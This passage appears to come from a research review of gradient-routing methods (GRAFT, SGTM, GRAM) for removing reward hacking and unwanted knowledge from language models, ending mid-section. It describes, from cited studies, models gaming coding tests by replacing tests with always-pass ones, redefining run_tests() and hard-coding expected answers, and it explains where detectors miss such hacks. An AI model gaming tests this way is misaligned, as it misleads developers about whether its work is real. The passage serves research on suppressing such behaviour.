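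GRAFT therefore needs the full model to keep making some honest attempts. The Countdown-Code runs met this condition, since trivial tests made up at most 38% of attempts before ablation. A developer could check during training whether nearly all successful attempts are flagged, which would indicate a problem. But undetectable hacks aren't flagged, so they would make the problem look smaller than it is.

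### How often penalties fail like this

Ward and colleagues looked for environments and detectors in which a penalty teaches the model to hack undetected. For the toy tasks, they adjusted the hacks and blind spots until training without a safeguard produced many detectable hacks and a penalty failed to suppress the undetectable ones. They did not make these adjustments to improve GRAFT's results, but having many detectable hacks probably helps GRAFT anyway, because it gives the forget adapter plenty of flagged examples.

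GRAFT's wins over penalties therefore all came in settings where penalties were known to fail. They show that routing can work where a penalty does not, but they don't show how often a developer will be in that position. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this.

Wong and colleagues designed their three environments to make hacking arise without prompting, not to make penalties fail, so the results give a rough indication of how often penalties fail. Plain penalties from a general-purpose probe or judge usually failed in the coding environment, and neither helped in the biography environment. In the medical environment, the judge reduced hacking somewhat and the probe had no effect. Penalties therefore usually failed across these six combinations of detector and environment, although some failures may be due to low recall or small penalties rather than a blind spot.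 Wong and colleagues did not try routing in any of the three environments, so we don't know whether GRAFT would have beaten the plain penalties, or the improved penalties that used stronger judges and easier problems.

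## Why do missed examples do so little damage?

A missed hack earns the full reward and updates the retain parameters, just as an honest success does. In the Qwen3-32B experiment and some of the toy tasks, GRAFT's deployed models hardly ever hacked, even though their retain adapters had trained on many missed hacks.

How much the retain adapter learns from missed hacks depends on how many occur and how much each one changes it. Ward and colleagues suggest three ways GRAFT could reduce these amounts, which they call preempting exploration, inoculation and absorption.

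### Three explanations and their predictions

Preempting exploration applies only to reinforcement learning. If the full model already gets its reward from a hack that the detector catches, it gains little by finding another. Under ordinary GRPO, if 60% of the attempts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a newly discovered hack scores 0.4 above the average. If 95% earn the reward, it scores only 0.05 above. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the drop smaller, but the advantage still falls from 0.82 to 0.23. In GRAFT, the protection comes from keeping missed hacks rare. One that does occur can still cause a large update to the retain adapter, because GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of its baseline.

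Inoculation reduces the effect of each missed hack. The software computes the loss with both adapters on, so if what the forget adapter learned from flagged hacks also makes missed hacks more likely, the model has less left to learn from the missed ones. When the model gives a single choice probability p, the push towards that choice is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.98 when p is 2% and 0.05 when p is 95%.

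Cloud and colleagues proposed that absorption happens in three steps. First, training on routed data creates features in the chosen region that are useful beyond that data. These features then reduce the network's errors on related data that was not routed. Finally, the smaller errors make the network less likely to learn the same features elsewhere. Ward and colleagues call the effect of smaller errors inoculation, and use "absorption" only for an update that strengthens existing features in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

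A model with one neuron in each adapter separates the two effects. Suppose a missed hack activates the retain neuron with strength a_R and the forget neuron with strength a_F, and training must still raise the score for hacking by an amount G. If gradient descent changes only the neurons' output weights, the retain neuron supplies:

G · a_R² / (a_R² + a_F²)

Inoculation reduces G, the amount the score still has to rise, and absorption reduces the fraction of that rise that the retain neuron supplies. If the score has to rise by 4 and both neurons respond equally, the retain neuron supplies 2. If flagged hacks have already raised the score by 3 and the forget neuron responds three times as strongly, the retain neuron supplies only 1/10 of the remaining 1, or 0.1.

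The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Preempting exploration | Missed kinds of hack stay rare even with both adapters on. There is no protection on a fixed dataset. |
| Inoculation | Missed hacks can be common, but each causes a small update. A forget adapter trained beforehand and then frozen works as well as one that keeps learning. |
| Absorption | Missed hacks change the forget adapter much more than the retain adapter. Freezing the forget adapter weakens the protection. |

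### When the caught hack spreads first

The Countdown-Code results fit preempting exploration, since the two kinds of hack that the detector missed never spread, even with both adapters on.

But a weaker incentive can't be the whole reason, because it slows the growth of both caught and missed hacks. Trivial tests probably became more common than the other two kinds of hack because they alone need no arithmetic.

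Preempting exploration therefore protects the retain adapter only if the caught hack is easier or more common than the missed one. If the missed hack spreads first, the full model settles on it, and training on it updates both adapters. That may be why GRAFT failed in the addition task with the detectable and undetectable hacks swapped.

This explanation also fails for the Qwen3-32B experiment, where the model imitated fixed records and did not explore, and for the toy tasks in which undetectable hacks kept appearing. In both cases, something must have limited what the retain adapter learned from the hacks in the training data.

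### What happens without routing

Deleting half of the new neurons is not enough by itself. GRAFT without routing also deletes an adapter at the end, but its models still hacked on about 22% of Countdown-Code attempts, and on about 80% of the command-line tasks when told to hack.

This control does not isolate the effect of missed hacks, because its retain adapter also learned from the hacks the detector would have caught. Filtering is a useful comparison because it keeps caught hacks away from the deployed parameters but has no forget adapter to learn from them. In the toy tasks, filtered models still learned undetectable hacks. Protection therefore seems to require both keeping caught hacks out of the retain parameters and training the forget parameters on them.

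In reinforcement learning, filtering also changes which hacks earn reward, so fixed text gives a cleaner comparison. In the bilingual experiment, a model trained with SGTM learned far less from missed Spanish stories than a model trained on filtered data did. The main difference was that SGTM's forget parameters had learned Spanish from the flagged stories and were active when the network processed the missed ones.

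Inoculation and absorption both predict the failure of DEMix. Its expert for unwanted stories was off during unwanted stories that were unlabelled, and inactive parameters can neither reduce the error nor take up part of the update.

### Freezing the forget adapter

Freezing an adapter stops it from absorbing anything, which lets us test inoculation separately. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on an unwanted trait, froze it, and trained a second adapter on data that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They then discarded the frozen adapter.

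In one of the researchers' nine set-ups, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. Training on harmful advice can make a model broadly malicious, and they wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French without this happening. They trained the first adapter on ordinary chat answers that another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt, and it answered in French about as often.

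Several results suggest that the frozen adapter works by leaving less for the main training to learn. In most set-ups, it lowered the loss at the start of that training. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size did about as badly as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several set-ups, but much less than one trained on the right trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly found that prompts worked only when their meaning fitted the unwanted trait.

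Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, sketched a theoretical explanation for this, in which the training signal favours a certain level of a trait whatever the prompt. If the prompt already brings the trait to that level, the signal does not push it higher. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of probabilities. If A is the log of the factor by which the prompt multiplies a response's probability, and β is a scaling constant, the reward that training still has to account for is the original reward minus β · A. A forget adapter could have the same effect as the prompt.

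Inoculation is less straightforward in reinforcement learning, because a model that is more likely to hack also produces more hacks to learn from. For a simple choice between hacking and not hacking, the average push towards the hack is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the model hacks and 1 − p is the size of each push. Raising p from 2% to 50% increases p(1 − p) from 0.02 to 0.25, and it doesn't fall back to 0.02 until p reaches 98%. So inoculation alone would protect the retain adapter well only if the full model almost always used the missed hack.

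In the Qwen3-32B experiment, where the training data was fixed, Ward and colleagues trained the forget adapter on the labelled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the unlabelled records. GRAFT did better than this frozen-adapter method in a single run of each, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain why missed examples do so little damage.

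But the comparison does not prove that absorption occurred. GRAFT's forget adapter also learned from the unlabelled hacks, so it was trained on about five times as many hacking records as the frozen adapter. It may simply have become better at predicting hacks, which would be a stronger form of inoculation.

Another possible explanation, from Riché and colleagues, is that whatever the second adapter learns about the unwanted trait builds on the frozen adapter and stops working when that adapter is removed. The same could happen in GRAFT. Missed hacks could then change the retain adapter a good deal and still do little damage to the deployed model, because those changes would have little effect without the forget adapter.

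### Why the rate fell below the original model's

These explanations could account for a retain adapter that learned little hacking, but not for one that made Qwen3-32B hack less than the original model when told to hack. Something must have pushed the retain adapter away from hacking.

The doubled gradient on flagged examples could have done this. Out of every 100 training records, 10 were labelled hacks, 40 were unlabelled hacks and 50 were honest. Treat each record as a single choice between hacking and honesty, and let p be the full model's probability of hacking. Each hack pushes the score for hacking up by 1 − p, and each honest record pushes it down by p. Ignoring the few anchor examples, the total push on each adapter is:

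- Retain: 40(1 − p) − 50p = 40 − 90p
- Forget: 40(1 − p) − 50p + 2 · 10(1 − p) = 60 − 110p

If the two adapters affect the score equally, the full model stops changing when the pushes on them add up to zero, at p = 0.5. The push on the retain adapter is then −5 and the push on the forget adapter is +5. The full model hacks at the same rate as the training data, but each further step moves the retain adapter away from hacking and the forget adapter towards it. Ablation removes the forget adapter and leaves the retain adapter, which these steps have moved away from hacking.

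Without routing, both adapters get a push of 50 − 100p. This is zero at p = 0.5, so neither adapter moves away from hacking. A model trained on perfectly filtered data gets little push in either direction, because it rarely hacks on ordinary prompts, which leaves little for training on the honest records to correct.

This explanation is consistent with the order of Ward and colleagues' results, though they did not propose or test it, and a real record contains thousands of choices. It requires only that labelled and unlabelled hacks look alike, which they do when the detector misses hacks at random.

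### Which parameters do missed examples change?

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in the bilingual model. They gave it test stories in both languages and treated every story as unlabelled, so no mask affected the result. For each story, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters, separately for the forget and retain parameters:

relative gradient = |∇θ| / |θ|

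Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The forget parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. We would expect both results if absorption were occurring, and Shilov and colleagues regard them as confirmation.

However, the retain parameters received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. Gradient size alone therefore doesn't explain why leakage from unlabelled Spanish was low. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too. A Spanish story might, for example, mostly strengthen features in the retain parameters that help with stories in any language.

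Dividing by the size of the parameters also makes the result harder to interpret. The forget parameters included only one in 32 of the attention heads and neurons. If individual weights are about equally large, |θ| for the forget parameters is less than a fifth of its value for the retain parameters. The forget parameters could therefore have a relative gradient several times larger than that of the retain parameters even if their actual gradient was smaller.

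These measurements come from a model trained with perfect labels. They show how a model that had already separated the languages would respond to unlabelled Spanish, but not whether the separation would develop as well if the detector had missed some Spanish from the start.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. In exploratory runs on toy tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation between the adapters' gradients. They did not publish the measurements and describe their evidence for absorption as weak. GRAFT still suppressed undetectable hacks in its toy tasks, so either it does not need a large difference in gradient size or another mechanism was mainly responsible for the suppression.

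The pseudonymous researcher wassname tried to produce absorption without routing in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026). The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, using a LoRA adapter in two halves, in the coding environment where a program can redefine its own tests. One half started aligned with the difference between the model's activations on hacked and clean solutions, and the other started with the opposite sign. Every attempt updated both halves.

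Removing the half aligned with hacking reduced the hack rate from 52.9% to 19.5%. When wassname reversed the signs, the deployed model hacked at a similar rate of 22%, so the direction of the starting weights may have had little effect on whether the hacking updates went into the removed half. The runs were short and the tests used only 32 prompts, so the difference between 19.5% and 22% is weak evidence either way.

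### How widely the forget parameters generalise

Inoculation and absorption both require the forget parameters to respond to examples that the detector missed. Cloud and colleagues found that a region can respond to far more than its labelled data. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the gradients for only one token, "California", to one dimension of the activations that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

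They found a similar spread in a 700-million-parameter model. They routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small group of neurons. They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model with a little general training, and retrained it on two biology texts to try to restore the lost knowledge. The loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. When they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, the increase on the biology text was 0.171, so most of the effect extended to words they had not routed.

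Ward and colleagues tested whether hacking spreads in the same way. They took the Qwen3-8B models trained on Countdown-Code and gave them problems from LeetCode and HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. For both, the model returned a solution file and a test file, as in Countdown-Code. The table gives the hack rates, and those for GRAFT are averages over eight runs.

| Problems | Starting model | GRAFT, both adapters on | GRAFT, forget adapter off |
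|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

On HumanEval, the models mostly replaced the tests with ones that always pass, as they had in Countdown-Code. On LeetCode, they mostly wrote the visible tests' expected answers directly into their solutions, a hack that is not possible in Countdown-Code. With both adapters on, they did this on 30.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the starting model, and the rate fell to 7.6% after ablation. The forget adapter had therefore learned something broad enough to encourage a kind of cheating that was absent from its training.

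The effect varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 15.1 percentage points on LeetCode and 7.7 on HumanEval. The low hack rate on LeetCode after ablation may also be partly due to the anchor updates, which had trained the retain adapter on honest solutions to LeetCode problems. But the anchor updates can't explain why switching on the forget adapter raised the rate, since the retain adapter was the same in both conditions.

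This transfer also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried five prompts that differed more from the Countdown-Code format. In one, the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them, and the full model still wrote in the expected answers on 40.6% of attempts, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. With the other four, the full model's hack rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's. The forget adapter had therefore not learned a general tendency to cheat that would appear in any coding task.

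Routing works only if what the forget parameters learn from caught hacks generalises to missed ones, unless the caught hacks keep the missed ones from arising. So if the detector misses one kind of hack, the model must produce enough of the kinds it catches to teach the forget parameters something that the missed kind shares. In the toy question-answering tasks, inserting "actually" and inserting "indeed" are nearly the same behaviour, so a feature learned from one could easily cover the other. Replacing a test and writing in its expected answers are less alike, and generalisation between them held under only some changes of prompt.

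## What do false alarms and routing itself cost in capability?

The forget parameters need to respond to more than the flagged examples, or deleting them would do little about the hacks the detector missed. But they can then also pick up honest skills, which the developer deletes along with the hacking. False alarms add to this loss by sending some honest attempts to the forget parameters alone. Routing also needs extra computation, partly to repair the damage.

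### One false alarm in a group of four

Suppose a model makes four honest attempts at a problem and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so ordinary GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure an advantage of −1. Training therefore reinforces the successes with a total advantage of 2.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags one of the successes. GRAFT leaves that attempt out of the baseline, which falls to 1/3, but still divides by the spread of all four rewards. The other success gets (1 − 1/3)/0.5, or +1.33, and each failure gets −0.67. The retain adapter learns nothing from the flagged success, so its total push towards success falls from 2 to 1.33.

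The table shows what the same false alarm would do under other methods. Each row gives the pushes on the parameters that the developer will deploy.

| Method | Unflagged success | Wrongly flagged success | Each failure | Total push towards success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| Routing | +1.33 | masked | −0.67 | +1.33 |
| Filtering | +1.41 | dropped | −0.71 | +1.41 |
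| Penalty of 2 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 10 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 | −0.98 |

Routing and filtering both lose about a third of the push towards correct answers. A penalty of 2 loses all of it, because the push away from the flagged correct answer cancels the push towards the other correct answer. A penalty of 10, which Ward and colleagues used in three of their toy tasks, lowers the average reward below the reward for wrong answers, so the update makes wrong answers more likely.

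GRAFT doubles the flagged success's advantage from 1.33 to 2.67, so the forget adapter's total push towards success is 4, three times the retain adapter's. The full model still learns to solve the problem, but most of what it learns is in the forget adapter, which the developer will delete. The developer would not be able to tell this from the reward during training.

The damage depends on which attempt the detector flags. If s successes and f failures remain unflagged, and σ is the spread of all the rewards, the retain adapter's total push towards success is:

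s · f / ((s + f) · σ)

In a group of 16 attempts with four successes, wrongly flagging a success reduces the push by 20%, compared with 2% for a failure. If the group has just one success and the detector flags it, the retain adapter learns nothing from the group, because the other 15 attempts all earned the same reward. False alarms therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where successes are rare. On average, though, random false alarms at a rate of 5% would reduce the push by about 5% in groups of 16.

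### How common hacking is

Precision depends on how common hacking is, so it can be a misleading guide to this cost. Take a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and suppose it checks 1,000 attempts:

| | If 2% are hacks | If 30% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 16 of 20 | 240 of 300 |
| Honest attempts flagged | 49 of 980 | 35 of 700 |
| Precision | 25% | 87% |
| Share of honest attempts misrouted | 5% | 5% |

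The retain adapter loses the same share of honest attempts in both cases, even though three-quarters of the flags are wrong in one and only an eighth are wrong in the other. A developer can therefore use the false-positive rate to estimate how much honest training data routing will waste.

Precision matters more for the forget adapter. When 2% of attempts are hacks, most flagged examples are honest, and they get the doubled gradient too. The forget adapter might then learn a lot about the task and little about hacking.

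Hack rates vary at least this much in practice. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, though the evaluators may have missed some cases. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. METR suggested that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function. The detector above would have a precision of about 10% on HCAST and 87% on RE-Bench. These rates come from tests of a finished model, so rates during training could differ.

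In reinforcement learning, the hack rate can also change a lot within one run. At the start of Qwen3-8B's Countdown-Code training, 2.0% of attempts used trivial tests and 4.7% contained a hack of any kind. If the detector had flagged every trivial test and 5% of honest attempts, about 20 hacks and 49 honest attempts from the first batch of 1,024 would have trained only the forget adapter. Later, when trivial tests peaked at 38% of attempts, flagged hacks would have outnumbered false alarms by more than ten to one. The forget adapter would have trained mostly on honest work at the start, when specialising in hacking mattered most. We don't know whether it would recover later in the run.

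Filters for pretraining text also produce many false alarms when their target is rare. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), with 98% recall but only 44% precision. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. If its precision was the same throughout that data, more than half of the removed text was harmless, or about 4.5% of the whole dataset. Routing with the same classifier would keep that harmless text in training but use it only to update parameters that the developer later deletes.

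### Misses and false alarms together

Shilov and colleagues studied both kinds of error at once in their bilingual experiment, where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge. They simulated detectors by varying recall and the false-positive rate independently. With 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, for example, 80% of the Spanish stories and 5% of the English ones would update only the forget parameters.

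Most of the remaining stories were classed as uncertain and updated all the parameters. However bad the simulated detector was, the confidently harmless class held 10% of the English stories, all correctly labelled, so SGTM had some reliable English data. The filter dropped every flagged story, so each false alarm left less English to train on.

When recall was below 100%, SGTM kept its advantage in removing Spanish across most of the grid, even with false alarms. It also had a higher loss on English across most of the grid. That gap was largest when recall was high and false alarms were rare, and it shrank as the detector got worse.

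SGTM's English was worse than the filtered model's, even though SGTM used more computation. Every model made one pass through its own data, so with a perfect detector SGTM processed about two and a half times as much text as the filtered model.

Both methods lose English stories to false alarms, but filtering may lose more from each one, so the shrinking gap on English does not mean that a bad detector is good for routing. In the bilingual model, flagged stories still update the embeddings, which remain after ablation. A model trained with SGTM can therefore learn a little from a misrouted English story, while a filtered model never sees it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

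Results for the whole grid are useful because a developer can usually choose the detector's threshold. To remove as much Spanish as SGTM does, a filter needs nearly perfect recall, which usually means a low threshold and many false alarms. With routing, the developer can accept more misses, set a higher threshold and misroute less of the harmless text. This could make up for some of SGTM's disadvantage on English, though how much would depend on the detector.

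### No test of false alarms in reinforcement learning

There is no similar grid for GRAFT. Ward and colleagues reduced their detector's recall to as little as 10% in the toy tasks, but none of their reinforcement-learning experiments varied the false-positive rate. The Countdown-Code detector flags only trivial tests. In the fine-tuning experiment, every labelled record came from the half of the data that contained hacking. We therefore can't tell from GRAFT's results on task performance what would happen with a detector that often flags honest work.

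Randomly flagging 5% of honest attempts would probably do little harm, because the other 95% teach the same skills. But real detectors tend to make systematic mistakes. A judge meant to catch hard-coded answers, for example, might also flag honest programs that treat an empty list as a special case. The retain adapter would then get almost no training on handling special cases, even if the overall false-positive rate was low.

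Absorption could make the problem worse. If the forget adapter learned to handle special cases from the flagged programs, it could also take up much of the learning from similar unflagged programs. In Wong and colleagues' experiments with penalties and filtering, less accurate detectors led to worse coding, which is a reason to test for this effect before relying on routing.

### Honest skills in the forget adapter

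Some honest skills can end up in the forget adapter even if the detector never raises a false alarm, because unflagged attempts update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest this may be one reason GRAFT often does worse at the task than a reward penalty.

Suppose a model initially gives the right answer 50% of the time, a score of 0, and training raises the score to 4, or 98%. If both adapters respond equally, each adds 2 points. Deleting the forget adapter then lowers the score to 2, and the model is right 88% of the time.

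Random false alarms at a rate of 5% would change this very little. The retain adapter would learn from 95% of the honest attempts. The forget adapter would learn from those too, and would get a double update from the other 5%. The retain adapter would supply 1.9 points instead of 2, for an accuracy of 87% after ablation. In this example, sharing ordinary learning between the adapters lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, and the false alarms lower it by one more.

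Further training in the target environment may not close the gap. Once the full model solves a problem on all 16 attempts, every reward is the same, so every advantage is zero. The retain adapter then stops learning from that problem, even if it can't yet solve it reliably by itself.

Ablating the forget adapter raised task performance in some tests and lowered it in others. When Ward and colleagues tested their Countdown-Code models on other programming problems, ablation raised task performance from 67.0% to 68.9% on HumanEval and from 27.2% to 31.3% on LeetCode. The adapter had also been causing hacking on both benchmarks. But in the four prompt variants where the full model hacked about as often as the starting model, ablation lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. The adapter had apparently learned something useful for those prompts.

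The version that does no routing but still deletes an adapter solved 72.5% of HumanEval problems, and GRAFT solved 68.9%, a gap of about four standard errors. On LeetCode, GRAFT was ahead by 2.3 points, which is within the noise. The two versions performed about equally on Countdown-Code itself, so any loss of capability from using the flags appears to vary between tasks.

### What happens without anchor updates

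Anchor updates are meant to prevent this loss by training the model with the forget adapter off. If the retain adapter lacks a skill, the model fails at some anchor attempts, and the update can then build the skill into the parameters that will be kept.

Removing the anchor updates made little difference on Countdown-Code, but in two of the six toy tasks it reduced task performance after ablation to near zero, and in another it reduced performance to below that of the untrained model. Average hack rates stayed about as low as with anchors, so a developer who checked only for hacking would have thought the method was working.

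Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor updates would become essential on Countdown-Code too if training continued longer. Those runs lasted 200 steps, compared with 500 to 2,000 for the toy tasks. This fits the idea that the retain adapter gradually comes to depend on the forget adapter, but the two settings also differ in model size and type of task. They did not try a longer Countdown-Code run. Removing the anchor updates in the toy tasks also removed the penalty on flagged anchor attempts, which further complicates the comparison.

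The effect of a false alarm depends on the choice of anchor. The LeetCode problems used as anchors for Countdown-Code gave the model no way to hack, so they needed no detector and every honest success could train the retain adapter. In the toy tasks, the detector's flags reduced the rewards for anchor attempts. A false alarm there would push the retain adapter away from an honest answer, which is much more harmful than leaving that answer out of its training.

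### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues measured how much general knowledge a model loses through routing when the labels come from a real classifier. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. An existing Wikipedia classifier scored each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labelled the article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens.

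The researchers added no artificial errors, but labelling whole articles creates many natural ones. An article about a disease might be labelled as medicine and still contain a lot of biology. They therefore compared SGTM with two filters, a weak one that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted them into amounts of computation. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

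loss = α · C^(−β)

Here C is the computation used in training, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each group of test articles. The curve gives the computation that an ordinary model would need to reach any given loss. The compute penalty is then:

penalty = 1 − (computation that gives an ordinary model the same loss) / (computation used by the full ordinary run)

A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have done as well with 5% less computation. A negative penalty means the method did better than ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

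| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Related sciences | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6% in some places. The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps and used the time saved to train on other articles. Routing's penalty compared with filtering is therefore more than 5%. In a later test, the model trained with the weak filter was about as good at general knowledge as the finished SGTM model 88% of the way through training, and the model trained with the strict filter reached that point at 83%.

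In related sciences, SGTM's penalty was 38% and the weak filter's was 7%. SGTM routed the same articles that the weak filter dropped, and both methods trained on all the articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, so the missing articles alone can't explain the difference. Routing must have made the model learn less from the related articles or lose some of what it learned.

A likely reason is that medical articles have enough in common with biology to train the forget parameters. If so, the mechanism that protects the model from biology the detector missed also removes some harmless knowledge. Shilov and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, because SGTM kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter and removed more biology than either filter. The compromise may suit a developer mainly worried about dangerous biology, but it would be a serious drawback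 for one building a medical assistant. With reward hacking, the model might similarly lose some of its skill at writing and editing tests.

The researchers repeated the experiment with military topics as the unwanted knowledge and history, biography and transport as the related subjects. SGTM again removed more of the unwanted knowledge for any given level of other knowledge retained, but the model again ended with a higher loss on the articles it was meant to keep learning from.

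The Wikipedia model already had an 85% compute penalty on biology before ablation, with the forget parameters still on. The flagged articles could update only a few neurons and one attention head in each block, evidently too little to learn biology well. Even the full model would therefore probably learn very little from a harmless article flagged by mistake.

A looser version of SGTM reduced this problem. It had 256 forget neurons per block instead of 64 and let flagged articles update the embeddings and the MLP output weights. Before ablation, its penalty was 30% on biology and 3% on related sciences, and it was 1% better than ordinary training on general knowledge. After ablation, its penalty on biology was 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. Looser masks let the full model learn more from flagged data, including any false alarms, but more of the unwanted knowledge remains after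 ablation.

### Extra computation and parameters

These compute penalties measure how much less the model learns from the same training run. Routing can also add operations to each training step and parameters to the model.

GRAM, the method with a removable module for each subject, used the same total training computation as an ordinary run. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with four modules of about 49 million parameters each. The full set adds about a quarter to the model's size, but only the modules in use need to run. General performance was nearly as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

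Smaller models lost a little more capability. On children's stories with four removable topics, GRAM reached the same loss on the other topics as an ordinary model 94% of the way through training, compared with 96% for filtering. In separate runs, GRAM's figure stayed at about 88% as the researchers increased the number of removable topics from four to 20.

GRAM also takes less computation than filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, one run replaced five filtered runs because the developer can switch the modules on and off in different combinations. This matters much less for reward hacking, where the developer wants only the version without the hacks.

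One of GRAM's settings might reduce the capability lost to false alarms. In the 800-million-parameter model, text about a removable subject updated the general parameters half the time, instead of never. General text mislabelled as one of those subjects would therefore still have trained the general parameters, at half the usual rate. The experiments did not test this, because every label was either correct or missing.

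GRAFT adds much less to the model. Its two adapters together increase the size of the three models by 0.4% to 1.2%, and the developer deletes half of that after training. The modified Adam needs an additional gradient for each adapter, but not for the original parameters, which stay fixed. The anchor updates add more work, especially in the toy tasks, where they required 25% more attempts than the target attempts alone.

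Engineering may be a bigger obstacle than computation. GRAFT needed custom training code, and Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading AI developers may prefer to avoid.

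## Which detectors can drive routing, and how should they be used?

Routing needs a detector whose flags are mostly correct, numerous enough to train the forget parameters, and spread over behaviour similar to what the detector misses. Ward and colleagues tested the last two requirements directly. When they reduced the detector's recall to as little as 10%, GRAFT still cut hacking in many of their toy tasks. But when they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in the addition task, the remaining flags covered too little of the behaviour, and hacking rose to about 60%.

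The need for correct flags is mostly inferred, partly from SGTM's rule that only confidently labelled examples should go in the unwanted class. The researcher wassname read this rule as a demand for high precision. In SGTM's bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied misses and false alarms together, while GRAFT varied only recall in reinforcement learning. Wassname's claim that earlier work on gradient routing had varied only recall, leaving the need for precision untested, is therefore right about GRAFT but wrong about SGTM.

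### Steering vectors as detectors

A developer may have no labels at all for a hack that nobody has seen before. In 2026, wassname tried to replace labels with a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to some concept. To get one for hacking, wassname ran about 20 pairs of solutions to LeetCode problems through Qwen3-4B, each pair consisting of a cheating solution and a clean one, and averaged the differences:

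v = mean(activations on the cheating solution − activations on the clean solution)

If the method works, an attempt whose activations point strongly along v is probably a hack. The developer can write the pairs before training starts, or have the model write them.

In the first results, from the coding environment where a program can redefine run_tests(), a model trained without routing hacked on 32.3% of test prompts, and a model routed with the steering vector hacked on none. But routing with a vector built from text about vampires and werewolves also reduced hacking to zero, and routing with a random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

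The cause was a shortcut in the training set-up. To make hacking appear quickly on a single graphics processor, wassname had added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 attempts for the first 30 steps. The model wrote the other attempts, so a vector could separate the two groups by author without responding to hacking. The 9.4% for the random direction is only about three hacks in 32 prompts, so even its difference from zero could easily be chance.

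A milder form of this problem may affect GRAFT's largest experiment. The hacking records used to train Qwen3-32B came from models that had been told to hack, while the honest records came from models that had not. Ward and colleagues removed the instruction from the records, but it may have left traces in how the models wrote and planned. The forget adapter could have used those traces to recognise unlabelled hacks, which would make routing look more robust to hacks the detector misses than it would be if the hacks had arisen without prompting.

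### Scores on realistic data

For a fairer test, wassname trained a model without the ready-made hacks, collected its honest and hacking attempts, and scored each vector as a detector. The score was an F-measure that gives precision more weight than recall:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

The table gives scores for vectors taken from four places in the model. The first column of scores is for a direction fitted to the true labels, which shows how well a single direction can score.

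| Where the vector comes from | True labels | Pairs written by the model | Hand-written pairs | Vampires and werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations between layers | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inside the LoRA adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Output of the LoRA adapter | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No vector made without labels scored above 0.5. With weight gradients, the vampire vector scored higher than the vector made from hand-written examples of hacking. Using the true labels raised the best score only to 0.69, so part of the difficulty comes from using a single direction.

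However, a low F-measure doesn't rule a detector out for routing. A detector with 10% recall and no false alarms scores only 0.36, yet GRAFT achieved useful results with detectors no better than that. The score also depends on how common hacking is. A detector with 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.13 if 1% of attempts are hacks and 0.83 if half of them are. A vector with a poor score might still produce a few reliable flags at a strict threshold. Full training runs, which wassname reports also gave a negative result, are stronger evidence against steering vectors.

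### Starting the adapters in opposite directions

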